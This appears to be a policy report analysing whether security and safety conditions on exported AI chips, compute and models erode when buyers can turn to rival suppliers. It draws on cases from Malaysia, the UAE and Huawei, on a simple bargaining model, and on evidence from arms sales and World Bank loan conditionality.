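# Can safety conditions on exported AI survive competition among suppliers?

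## What is exported and what conditions are attached

Most countries that use advanced AI get it from abroad. Their governments and companies buy chips, rent processing power ("compute"), subscribe to models that run on a foreign company's machines, or download models to run themselves. The states and companies that supply these things can attach conditions, which are things a buyer must do, allow or refrain from doing to get or keep access. Safety conditions are meant to prevent misuse, theft or accidents, while other conditions are meant to win the supplier money or political influence. Any condition may burden the buyer, and a buyer who objects can look for a supplier who asks for less.

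Malaysia is a recent case. Its government plans a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million), which is to give the country more control over its own data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Officials were seriously evaluating the Ascend 910C, an AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei, wrote Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*. The obvious alternative is the American company Nvidia, whose chips are better by a wide margin but now come with paperwork. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries where it sees a raised risk of diversion, that is, of chips passing to someone the exporter never approved. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing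 Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also obliges chip exporters and data centres to look into who their customers are and who owns them. (The bureau runs export controls for the US Commerce Department.)

Malaysia only partly fits the simple model in which a government wants advanced AI, one supplier asks for audits and limits on use, and another asks for neither. Bloomberg's report came out ten weeks before the licence requirement, so Malaysia was not looking at Huawei to escape that rule. Malaysia had signed nothing, so there are no Huawei terms to compare with the American ones. The US government had also warned in 2025 that using the 910C anywhere in the world could break US export rules, which makes the Chinese offer riskier than it looks. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that by November the Malaysian government was telling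 its data centres to comply with the American rules, which shows that a buyer can consider other suppliers and still comply.

### Three forms of export

The value of a safety condition depends first on the form of the export, which determines what the supplier can still see and switch off afterwards.

Chips are the hardest export to track. IFP, a Washington think tank, slightly overstated the problem when it argued, in a response to a Commerce Department consultation, that direct chip sales give up both visibility and control as soon as the hardware leaves the country. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said in July 2025 that an inspector could visit a data centre and count the racks, which stand about 2.4 metres tall and hold servers weighing 1,600 kilograms, according to The National (2025). Nvidia has also built a location check into its Blackwell generation of chips. But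 an inspector has to know which building to visit. In December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that his officials were struggling to enforce the American rules because they had no proper records of who had bought the chips. He asked Washington for the importers' names, as The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported. Even a perfect count of racks would show only where the chips are, not what they are computing. If a supplier objects to how its chips are being used, its main option is to withhold the next shipment.

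Remote access leaves the supplier with much more control. A customer can rent compute and run its own software on it, or use a hosted model over a network while the model stays on computers controlled by its developer or a cloud company. In both cases, as IFP points out, the operator can check who the customer is, keep records of basic usage and revoke access. These powers depend more on who operates the machines than on where the machines are, so an American cloud company can keep all of them while running a data centre in the buyer's country.

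However, a supplier that can switch off a buyer's access may not be able to see what the buyer is doing. Some buyers want confidential computing, a hardware technique that protects data while the chip is working on it. IFP recommends offering it to governments worried about foreign snooping, since the operator would still control and monitor the overall capacity. The operator would know who is renting capacity and how much, but might not know what they use it for. The developer of a hosted model is better placed because it runs the model itself and can filter requests, refuse them or withdraw the model. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes one such withdrawal in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models for everyone after a US export directive.

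Rented compute also makes it harder to say who the supplier is. When a Malaysian data centre full of Nvidia chips rents capacity to a Chinese firm, the United States has licensed the chips and Nvidia has sold them, but the data centre's operator can cut off the firm's access. The November rule tries to regulate such rentals by making the export of the chips depend on whom the data centre will later serve.

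The third form is the open-weight model, whose weights (the numerical parameters a model acquires in training) anyone can download and run on their own machines. A leading example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. After release, the developer has no usage records and cannot shut the model off. It can do little more than shape the model before release, write terms into the licence and decide what to publish next.

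A single product can also combine several forms of export. IFP describes Chinese "all-in-one" boxes that bundle chips, software and open-weight models for use on the customer's premises. Chinese customers buy the vast majority of them, but Huawei and the speech-technology company iFlytek advertise sales of one box to nearly 70 foreign countries. The buyer gets an AI system that can run without any connection to its maker.

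### Kinds of condition

*Use restrictions* limit what the buyer may do with the product. For example, the November 2026 rule restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries, but it exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The same Chinese customer may therefore rent the same chips for one purpose but not another. Unless someone can check the purpose, a use restriction depends largely on the customer's word.

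*Security requirements* cover how the buyer protects what it has received. Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* reports that G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, is building what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment to standards that the United Arab Emirates and the United States agreed on. The standards include NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls for information systems. Such measures guard against theft by outsiders and staff but do little to prevent misuse by the buyer.

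*Audits and reporting* let the supplier check compliance. The most detailed published example is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025 but which never took effect. The next administration announced four months later that it would rescind the rule. It sorted countries into three tiers of access to chips. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, sets out 19 requirements that a company from a top-tier country would have had to meet to get general permission to deploy chips abroad. These ranged from reporting on chip installations to vetting staff and recording how it disposed of old equipment. Later arrangements are harder to judge. When the Commerce Department authorised Blackwell chips for G42 and the Saudi company Humain in November 2025, it made the export contingent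 on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Two months later, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) was still raising the question of publicising those requirements, and outsiders cannot check how rigorous they are.

*Built-in safeguards* are technical measures in or around the product that work whether or not the buyer cooperates. Examples include Nvidia's location check and the safeguards on hosted models that refuse or block dangerous requests. Those on hosted models are strong enough to interfere with testing. Woodward and Rogoyski note that when British and American government testers compared the hacking abilities of leading models in July 2026, they ran the closed American models with system-level safeguards off to reduce refusals and measure the models' full capabilities.

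*Limits on resale and on third-party users* apply beyond the first buyer. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a giant AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) stated that the campus's compute was only for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers, with identity checks on customers. This limit matters a good deal because the site's builders hope to serve nearly half of the world's people. Buyers also seem to find this kind of condition the hardest to interpret. The day before the November rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister was asking Washington to clarify how it treated data centre services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026).

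### Safety, politics and commerce in one contract

The UAE's May 2025 agreement with the United States contains commercial as well as safety conditions. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) lists "strong protections to prevent the diversion of U.S.-origin technology", which is a safety condition. The same paragraph includes a UAE commitment to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. This commitment is commercial and does not make the exported chips any safer.

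The investment term had a measurable standard, whereas some American officials felt that the accord lacked sufficiently detailed security conditions, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that Washington approved the first large shipments that October, for American companies operating in the UAE, after the UAE had agreed to reciprocal investments.

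Political conditions require the buyer to take sides. Under American pressure, G42 had earlier begun removing Chinese hardware and selling its Chinese investments, according to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters story published by KSL. One rough test of whether a condition is about safety or politics is whether a supplier who did not care who won the market would still want it. Such a supplier would want customer checks but not matching investments. The removal of Huawei equipment is harder to classify, because a rival's hardware might leak data, but Huawei also loses a customer. Selling the investments looks more like a demand for political alignment, though a defender could answer that shareholdings are one way technology leaves a company.

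Many terms serve both safety and other aims. IFP wants the United States to favour American-operated cloud services over chip sales, partly for safety, because the operator can identify customers and cut them off, and partly because the arrangement makes it harder for Chinese competitors to get a foothold. Even the rules against diversion, the core of American chip policy, serve rivalry with China as well as safety. They still belong among the safety conditions, because a diverted chip escapes all the others.

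Distinguishing between kinds of condition matters because a supplier can drop one and keep another. In July 2026 the United States let the UAE government and a list of approved companies, including G42, receive advanced chips without a licence. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) observed that removing the licences also removed the security conditions placed on earlier shipments. The UAE's promise of matching investment remained, and the Bureau of Industry and Security highlighted it in its announcement. Buyers may also treat the conditions differently. A government that rejects an American package may be willing to accept the audits but object strongly to the required investment.

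### Who supplies AI in late 2026

The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to a figure that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Most of the major AI companies are American or Chinese.

The American lead in chips is very large. IFP cites estimates that China produced between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, well short of its own needs, and puts American vendors' output for that year at around 11 million. These counts understate the gap because Huawei's chips are weaker. Buyers can still point to Huawei as a rival supplier. It has been exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt and plans to sell a new chip, the Ascend 960, from 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). A country that cannot get enough Huawei chips can now also rent them, because Huawei's cloud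 business opened its Ascend 950 computing service to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

The main American cloud providers are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and the main Chinese ones are Huawei and Alibaba. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI lead in hosted models. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba lead in open-weight models, and France's Mistral offers buyers an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers. G42 is harder to classify because it buys American chips in order to sell AI services to others.

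Washington thought it could ask for so much because of the American lead. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* says Biden-era policy assumed that foreign governments would accept burdensome procedures to get superior technology. Whether they will depends on what rival suppliers offer, and those offers omit some conditions but carry others. Huawei's chips come without American reporting duties, but buyers risk American penalties and depend on Huawei for software and replacements. The supplier cannot shut off a downloaded model, but a model the size of Kimi K3 needs a great many chips to run, and those may well come with conditions.

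"Licence-free" exports still carry conditions. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the approved companies in the UAE are still subject to the separate American licence requirements for particular end uses and end users. G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau gives notice otherwise, and G42 must apply again if it has not become an American company by then.

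## Why a rival supplier weakens a condition

In February 2025, before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, Microsoft asked the new US administration to loosen it. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that customers in the middle tier of countries feared running short of American technology and would look elsewhere, which would make the rule a "gift" to China's AI sector. Semafor's *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs* (2025) reported that he also said Beijing was using the rule to present itself as the more dependable supplier. Smith was objecting mainly to limits on quantity, but the same reasoning applies to audits and use restrictions. The rule never took effect, so nobody found out whether those customers would have left.

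The Trump administration reasons in much the same way. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 set up a programme to export the whole range of American AI products and so keep other countries from "turning to our rivals". Gahntz points out in *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) that the only rival the administration has in mind is China. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) criticised the plan for treating the rest of the world as a market that China will supply if the United States does not.

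### Five premises

The claim that competition wears down safety conditions (the erosion argument, for short) depends on five premises:

1. The condition costs the buyer something.
2. The rival's offer is a real substitute.
3. The supplier would rather waive the condition than lose the deal.
4. The suppliers have not agreed on common terms.
5. The supplier can enforce the condition only while it keeps some leverage over the buyer.

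Some conditions clearly burden the buyer. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, Nvidia told cloud companies using its chips in November 2026 that they must earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. One buyer said this would "definitely hurt business". The same requirement would hardly affect a cloud company with no Chinese customers, so a rival supplier could not win that company over by dropping the requirement.

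A rival supplier weakens a condition only if it is available to the particular buyer. In *Negotiating over Transparency*, the political scientist McLean compares two World Bank borrowers that might have turned to China instead. China funded 280 aid projects in Pakistan between 2000 and 2017 and approved new ones every year. In Argentina, it approved none until 2007 but had approved 67 by 2017. Pakistan could therefore plausibly tell the Bank that it had an alternative, while Argentina could not, at least before 2007.

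If every supplier insisted on the same condition, a buyer could not escape it by switching. This report later examines whether agreements to do this hold, using evidence from the nuclear, export credit and drone trades.

World Peace Foundation's *Towards a world with a greatly reduced arms trade?* defines leverage as coercive power in a relationship between governments, which one of them can use to set the terms of a deal or to walk away from it. A supplier has most of its leverage before delivery. A rival supplier can therefore weaken a condition both when the buyer negotiates and later, when the buyer decides whether to comply.

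### What the buyer will bear

A little algebra shows how much a buyer will put up with. Let V1 be what the first supplier's product is worth to the buyer, P1 its price and k the cost to the buyer of meeting the conditions. V2 and P2 are the value and price of a rival product that comes without conditions. The buyer accepts the first supplier's offer if

V1 − P1 − k ≥ V2 − P2

If there is no rival, the right-hand side is zero, because the buyer's only alternative is to go without.

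Suppose the first supplier's product is worth 100 to the buyer (V1) and priced at 60 (P1), so without conditions the buyer would gain 40. With no rival, the buyer will accept conditions that cost it up to 40. Now suppose a rival offers a worse but cheaper product, worth 70 and priced at 45. The buyer could gain 25 from the rival, so it will accept the first supplier's conditions only if they cost it no more than 15. If the rival's product improves until it is worth 80 and its price stays the same, that limit falls to 5.

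| Rival's offer | Buyer's gain from the rival | Largest k the buyer will bear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 |
| V2 = 70, P2 = 45 | 25 | 15 |
| V2 = 80, P2 = 45 | 35 | 5 |
| V2 = 80, P2 = 45, and switching costs 10 | 25 | 15 |

The rival's product remains inferior throughout, and the buyer never buys it as long as the first supplier keeps k below the limit. The rival still weakens the condition because the buyer could switch. Each unit of improvement in the rival's product lowers the limit by one unit, and a price cut by the rival has the same effect.

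V is the product's value to this buyer, which may have little to do with its rank in technical tests. A former American official who promoted US technology abroad wrote in The Cipher Brief's *Global AI Leadership* that most countries want AI that is good enough for basic needs and works with their existing systems, not the most advanced AI. For such a buyer, V1 and V2 may be close even when the American product is far more advanced, which would leave the American supplier little room to impose conditions.

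The first supplier can impose more burdensome conditions if its offer suits the buyer better. IFP's *America’s AI Exports Program* recommends export packages of different sizes, because many developing countries have no use for a whole data centre. IFP's concern is market share, but a better fit also raises V1, and so raises the burden the buyer will tolerate.

### When the supplier gives way

If a condition costs more than the buyer will bear, the supplier has to choose between waiving it and losing the sale. Let m be the supplier's margin, meaning whatever it gains from the deal. Let h be the harm it expects from its own sale without the condition, and r the harm it expects if the rival makes the sale instead. Waiving the condition leaves the supplier with m − h, and holding out leaves it with −r. So it waives the condition when

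m − h > −r

With a margin of 10 and a harm of 30, waiving the condition leaves the supplier at −20. If the supplier thinks that no harm will follow from losing the sale (r = 0), holding out leaves it at 0, so it holds out. If it thinks that the rival's sale would do harm of 25 (r = 25), holding out leaves it at −25, so it waives the condition. The supplier is equally greedy and the product equally dangerous in both cases. The decision changes only because the supplier believes the buyer will go to a rival.

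The same inequality rearranges to m > h − r, which means the supplier waives the condition when its gain is larger than the harm its sale adds compared with not selling. In the second example, the sale adds 5 units of harm and earns the supplier 10. So even a supplier who is right about the rival may leave the world worse off by selling.

The supplier's choice also depends on how sure it is that the rival will deliver. If it sees only an even chance, r is 12.5 and it should keep the condition. With these numbers, waiving it makes sense only if the supplier is more than 80 per cent sure the rival will deliver.

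The inequality leaves out a third choice, to keep the condition and cut the price. Suppose the rival has improved, so the buyer's limit is 5, and the condition costs the buyer 15. By lowering its price from 60 to 50, the first supplier could keep both the buyer and the condition. That would use up its whole margin, but if the condition prevents all the harm, the supplier ends at 0, which is better than −20 or −25. A supplier that drops a safety condition without first trying a discount may not care much about the harm, or it may fear that every other customer will ask for the same price.

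In the chip trade, Nvidia collects the margin, while the US government writes the licence conditions and worries about the harm. A company that gave no weight to harm would waive any condition that blocked a sale, unless a government stopped it. But governments also have gains to consider. Leicht's *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* lists three for the United States: a lasting source of revenue for its AI industry, less room for future Chinese exports, and better products as more people use them. If officials valued these gains at 25, m would rise from 10 to 35, and they would waive the condition even with r at zero, when they believed the buyer had no other supplier.

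### "They will buy it anyway"

In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, the political theorist Christensen calls this claim the inconsequence argument and describes its use in the arms trade. Defenders of weapons sales to apartheid-era South Africa used it. So did Philip Hammond, the British foreign secretary, after Hong Kong's police used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters in 2014. He said the police could have bought the gas from the United States.

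The claim is sometimes true, but a supplier has to decide before it knows. According to Christensen, it would first need to find out how much the buyer wants, of which products and when; whether other sellers can meet that demand at the time, and at what price; and whether their governments might refuse or revoke the licences. Naming another seller doesn't answer these questions. Christensen would start by presuming that the sale does make a difference, because a buyer normally picks a supplier for some advantage in quality or price, and the sale gives the buyer that advantage.

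One more seller can also increase the total harm by pushing prices down, so that the buyer can afford more weapons. Christensen argues that a government cannot plausibly claim to know that its exports make no difference if it does not know how much it has allowed. In 2015, for example, Britain issued an open licence for a company to sell Hong Kong unlimited quantities of tear gas and other crowd-control equipment.

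His main objection is that such sales also insult the victims, who can reasonably conclude that the exporting country does not care what happens to them. That harm remains even if another seller would supply the same weapons. The objection seems to apply to AI sold for watching dissidents, but much less to a chip that a smuggler might divert.

Huawei's AI chips offer a current test of the claim. The Ascend 910C had sold out in China by late August 2026, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). In mid-September, Huawei admitted that it could not meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Within days, it was reported to have postponed its global chip rollout because demand at home was too high (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

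Malaysia was considering the 910C in those same weeks, though it was unclear how many chips it wanted (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*). An American official who said then that Malaysia would get its chips anyway would have had to explain where Huawei would get them. That might be easier to explain now, because Huawei rents out computing power overseas and has brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months. A supplier that relies on this claim has to keep checking it, since it may be false of chips one autumn and true of rented compute by the winter.

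The people who make the claim often gain from it. Microsoft, which warned that customers would turn to China, planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide that year, more than half of it in the United States. A company in that position has good reason to overestimate r and little reason to investigate it, though its warning may still be right. Buyers also have reason to exaggerate. After the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme for buying a Russian air defence system, Turkey threatened to buy Russian jets as well. Many observers thought this was a bargaining tactic because Turkey had invested heavily in maintaining its American F-16s, according to the Stimson Center's *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* (2023).

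A false claim that the buyer could go elsewhere can weaken conditions as much as a true one, because the supplier acts on what it believes. The Stimson Center warns that inflated fears of losing a partner can produce a race to the bottom, in which the United States keeps loosening its conditions to save a relationship that serves neither its security nor its values. It also points out that American officials defend arms sales inconsistently. They say the sales bring lasting influence over the buyer, but they justify selling without conditions by saying the buyer could easily go elsewhere, which would mean the influence is small.

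For AI exports, the two beliefs are at least partly compatible because they may be true at different times. A government that hasn't built anything yet can choose freely between American and Chinese systems. Once it has trained its staff and written its software for one of them, switching is expensive. So the pressure to waive conditions should be stronger at the first sale than at renewal. A supplier might even leave conditions out at first and add them later, though a buyer who expected this would find the offer less attractive.

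### Four forms of erosion

A condition can lose its force in four ways. The supplier may write fewer or weaker conditions into the contract. It may keep the conditions but not enforce them, by ignoring a breach or renewing a licence despite one. The buyer may break the condition, whether or not the supplier notices. Or the buyer may leave, and the condition, though unchanged, will no longer apply to it.

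The buyer's test shows how a buyer can accept a condition and then break it. With the original numbers, the buyer gains 40 from the first supplier before the cost of conditions and 25 from the rival, so it will accept any condition that costs up to 15. If it accepts one that costs 10, it can save that 10 by cheating. If the supplier is certain to cut off a buyer it catches, the buyer loses 15 when caught, the difference between the two offers. But if the chance of discovery is only one in three, the expected loss is 5, so the buyer is better off cheating. At those odds, it will obey only conditions that cost up to 5. When the rival's product improves to 80, the buyer will accept conditions that cost up to 5 and obey those that cost up to about 1.7. The second limit falls further if the supplier hesitates to cut off a paying customer.

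Researchers usually count written conditions because contracts are easier to collect than evidence of behaviour. Hernandez (2015), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, does this for World Bank loans to Africa and gives every condition the same weight because there is no objective way to compare their severity. McLean's account of bargaining suggests that equal weighting can hide important losses. Borrowers should fight hardest against conditions that threaten their hold on power, such as rules that open government spending to scrutiny. A count might fall only from twelve to eleven even though the most important condition was dropped. An AI contract could similarly lose its audits but keep a dozen reporting forms.

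Counts also exclude buyers who leave. Suppose one buyer accepts twelve conditions and another accepts two. If the second goes to a rival, the average rises from seven to twelve even though the supplier has not become stricter. Hernandez describes how Angola turned down a reform programme from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank after its civil war and borrowed $2 billion from China. The database he uses has, for whatever reason, no information on conditions for Angola, so his averages leave out the clearest case of a borrower choosing another lender.

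The number of conditions can also rise when suppliers compete. Hernandez reasons that the World Bank might respond to a new lender by adding conditions, if the borrower takes both loans and the extra debt makes it a riskier customer. Similarly, a supplier that discovers chips being diverted through one country may write stricter rules for that country's neighbours.

An American rule of November 2026 put new restrictions on chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. By a count of conditions, this is a clear tightening, and it is evidence against the idea that conditions only ever get weaker. But a count would not show Malaysia's trouble enforcing the rule. The timing fits the buyer's test, since Huawei was short of chips and American suppliers could ask for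 more. However, the rule was aimed at Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, so Huawei's shortage may have had nothing to do with it.

### Why a condition might survive

Treating k purely as a cost may be the weakest part of the erosion argument. A buyer that installs strong security to satisfy its supplier also protects itself from thieves. If the security costs the buyer 12 and is worth 8 to it, the net cost is 4. That is below the limit of 5 that applies with the improved rival, so the condition survives. Some conditions may be worth more to the buyer than they cost, so a supplier could gain customers by imposing them. The benefit to the buyer is smallest when a condition protects other people. For example, a government that wants AI in order to spy on its opponents gains nothing from a rule against it.

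Differences in quality and the difficulty of switching suppliers also protect conditions. The Stimson Center lists spare parts, training, maintenance and compatibility with existing equipment among the things that tie a buyer to an arms supplier. By the end of 2022, Turkey had not switched on its Russian air defence system because it feared further sanctions and the loss of aircraft sales from the West. Pakistan, however, bought more from China whenever the United States cut it off, even though it valued its F-16s throughout the repeated American suspensions, and China's weapons became more advanced over the years. Conditions that buyers accept because a rival's product is poor may last only until that product improves. The Stimson Center thinks narrow conditions are less likely than a broad embargo to drive a buyer away, presumably because they restrict less of what the buyer gains.

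Suppliers can compete on trust as well as price, and a buyer may prefer one whose products have passed serious checks. But buyers also want to know that their supply will continue. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* argues that the American action of June 2026 treated allies as adversaries and would push them towards AI of their own. The power to cut off a buyer's access makes a condition enforceable, but it also gives the buyer reason for fear. It therefore belongs in k in the buyer's test, even if the supplier never uses it. A supplier could reduce k by promising to cut off access only for specified breaches, if buyers believed the promise.

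Abiri (2025) criticizes this kind of reasoning more broadly in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He writes about rules for a country's own AI developers, where governments argue that they must drop safety rules or lose a race. He replies that leads in AI do not last, that good rules need not slow companies down, and that a country without safeguards is less secure. He argues that the race argument persists because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

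Abiri's second reply carries over to exports quite well. If clear rules reduce a company's uncertainty, as he argues, then k may be smaller than buyers and sellers claim. In his first reply, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, which is a good reason not to give up safety for a lead that will soon disappear. But for an exporter, the shrinking gap also means that V2 is catching up with V1 and that the buyer's limit is falling.

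## Does the World Bank ask for less when China also lends?

Foreign aid offers the best-documented test of the erosion argument. The World Bank has records of its loan conditions going back to 1980, and around 2000 China began offering many of the same borrowers money without demanding policy reforms. If the argument is right, the Bank should have asked less of countries that could turn to China. The Bank's conditions mostly concern budgets, laws and public administration, not safety, but they burden the borrower and Chinese lenders leave them out. Chinese lenders have terms of their own, often requiring the borrower to hire Chinese companies or pledge natural resources as collateral.

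### Prior actions and benchmarks

The Bank attaches policy conditions mainly to budget support, which goes into a government's general funds rather than to a particular road or school. Budget support makes up about a quarter of the Bank's lending and came to $117 billion over a decade, according to *Pleasing the Principal* (Clark and Dolan 2020).

A prior action is a reform that the borrower must carry out before the Bank's board approves a loan or, for some older loans paid in instalments, before a later instalment. For a 2002 loan, for example, Peru agreed to privatise its electricity generation company. Clark and Dolan report that Bank staff rarely ask the board to waive a prior action. In an emergency, staff negotiate actions that the government can manage quickly. A concession to the borrower is therefore likely to appear in the list of prior actions itself.

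Benchmarks were progress markers. In 2001, for example, Lesotho agreed to a benchmark that required it to release a monthly report on its budget. Missing a benchmark did not necessarily stop the Bank from paying out the loan, and after 2005 benchmarks were not binding. The Bank abolished them in 2012. Because borrowers have little reason to fight over benchmarks, competition from China should reduce only the number of prior actions, which borrowers have good reason to resist.

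### Fewer conditions in Africa

The number of conditions has fallen. The Bank's average loan to an African country carried 36.5 conditions in 1988 and 20 or more in almost every year until 2007, but only 7.6 in 2013, according to Hernandez. Chinese lending grew quickly towards the end of this period, but the timing alone doesn't show that it caused the fall.

Much of the fall has other causes, however. Clark and Dolan learned in an interview that Bank staff had concluded that budget-support loans contained too many conditions. After 2012, the staff cut the typical number from 10–11 to 7–8 for borrowers in general, with or without a Chinese offer. Abolishing benchmarks would also have lowered any count that included them. In the worldwide data used in *Assessing the Impact of China’s Aid on the World Bank Conditionality* (Maroof 2020), loans averaged 11 benchmarks and 13 prior actions.

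Hernandez tried to separate China's influence from such general trends. He examined how the average number of conditions per loan in 54 African countries between 1980 and 2013 varied with the aid that various donors had promised each country a year earlier. His model controls for lasting differences between countries, changes that affected all of them in the same year, debt, economic growth and the number of policy areas a loan covers. But the figures on Chinese aid start only in 2000 and come from media reports, because China publishes no full breakdown by country. Gaps in the data leave between 87 and 140 observations for China, each covering one country in one year.

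Hernandez estimates that the World Bank sets 15 per cent fewer conditions when Chinese aid nearly triples. His model uses the natural logarithm of Chinese aid, and an increase of one in the logarithm means multiplying the aid by about 2.7. The abstract of his published article wrongly gives the 15 per cent reduction as the result "for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid", which would be a much larger effect.

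The 15 per cent figure is also doubtful. Hernandez gets it by applying a formula for proportional changes to his main estimate, −0.153. But he labels his estimates as marginal effects, which in this kind of model are changes in the number of conditions. On that reading, which Maroof shares, nearly tripling Chinese aid removes 0.15 of a condition, or 1 per cent of the conditions on a loan that has 15. The percentage reading also implies, implausibly, that French aid raises the number of conditions by 219 per cent and that a country whose income per head nearly tripled would face almost no conditions.

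The effect looks larger for a country that goes from no Chinese aid to an ordinary amount. China promised low-income African countries an average of $47 million each per year. Going from zero to that amount adds about 17.7 to the logarithm, which by simple multiplication means between two and three fewer conditions. This figure is very rough because it depends on how Hernandez handles zeros, which is by adding 1 to every amount before taking the logarithm. But this comparison is more relevant to the erosion argument, which is about whether the borrower has any alternative.

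The Bank's conditions might also affect Chinese lending, since a government that dislikes them may turn to Beijing. Hernandez uses the previous year's aid because this year's conditions cannot have caused last year's loan. But a government that is quarrelling with the Bank this year was probably doing so last year too, and may have approached China then. This would link Chinese aid with more conditions, so it would hide the effect he found rather than create it. A bigger worry is that a third factor, such as an oil discovery, could attract Chinese lenders and also improve the government's finances, so that the Bank saw less need for reform. Adjusting for debt and reserves deals with only part of this problem.

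If foreign money of any kind made the Bank more lenient, aid from the established donors, mainly Western countries and Japan, should do so too. Hernandez found that this aid mostly made no clear difference, and that after 2000 French and British aid was associated with more Bank conditions. He reasons that these donors are influential members of the Bank and are unlikely to compete with it.

Hernandez finds that aid from Kuwait and the UAE to middle-income African countries was associated with fewer World Bank conditions over the whole period, but not from 2000 onward. He suggests that the two countries had begun to coordinate with the Bank, and notes that the UAE started reporting its aid to the established donors' committee in 2010. If he is right, rival suppliers can become partners. But the shorter period also has much less data, so any effect would be harder to detect.

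Hernandez expected middle-income countries to benefit most from having another lender, because they have more bargaining power. He found the opposite for Chinese aid, which had a clear effect only in low-income countries. China gave these countries about 30 per cent more on average than middle-income countries, so they may have had the better alternative to the World Bank despite being poorer.

Two cases that Hernandez describes show that established lenders' influence depends on whether a rival can replace what they offer. After the fall of President Hosni Mubarak in 2011, Egypt turned down a $3 billion loan it had already agreed with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The loan required more open public finances and better-targeted subsidies. Egypt instead took a $1 billion unconditional grant from Qatar and Saudi Arabia. The Democratic Republic of the Congo was negotiating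 a $9.2 billion deal with China in 2008, but signing it would have disqualified the country from large-scale debt relief by the Bank, the IMF and the established donors. China's money could not replace that relief, so Congo gave in to the established lenders, cutting the deal to $3 billion and dropping the mining assets it had offered as collateral.

### Little sign of an effect worldwide

Maroof repeated the test for 132 countries between 2001 and 2014, using improved data that identified which Chinese projects had stalled or fallen through. Maroof reported that an accurate replication of Hernandez "proved impossible". In Africa, nearly tripling Chinese aid was associated with 0.06 fewer prior actions per World Bank loan, less than half of Hernandez's figure. The effect came from cheap development aid. Loans on more commercial terms, which made up more than half of Chinese finance, had no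 detectable effect. This fits the buyer's test, since a cheap loan is a better alternative than an expensive one. The number of benchmarks did not clearly change, which also fits the test, although that result for Africa is based on only 62 observations.

Across all 132 countries, Maroof found no clear effect on prior actions and concluded that the result was limited to Africa, the region that received the most Chinese aid. Maroof also ran a model that covers every region and lets the effect of Chinese aid vary between them. In that model, the effect in Africa is almost exactly zero, and no other region differs from it significantly. The African result is therefore uncertain, because it depends on analysing Africa separately, with just 121 observations.

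Clark and Dolan studied budget-support loans worldwide from 2005 to 2018 and counted only prior actions. They were mainly interested in American influence, and found that countries received fewer conditions when they voted more closely than usual with the United States in the UN General Assembly. Going from the closest voting record to the most distant raised the number of conditions by 30 per cent.

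They found no clear effect of Chinese aid on the number of conditions. Their best estimate is that increasing Chinese aid by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely values vary, reduces the number of conditions by 1.8 per cent, with a margin of error from nearly 5 per cent fewer to about 1 per cent more. A large worldwide effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Maroof's estimate for Africa is roughly 4 per cent on the same scale, which falls within that range, so the two studies do not really contradict each other.

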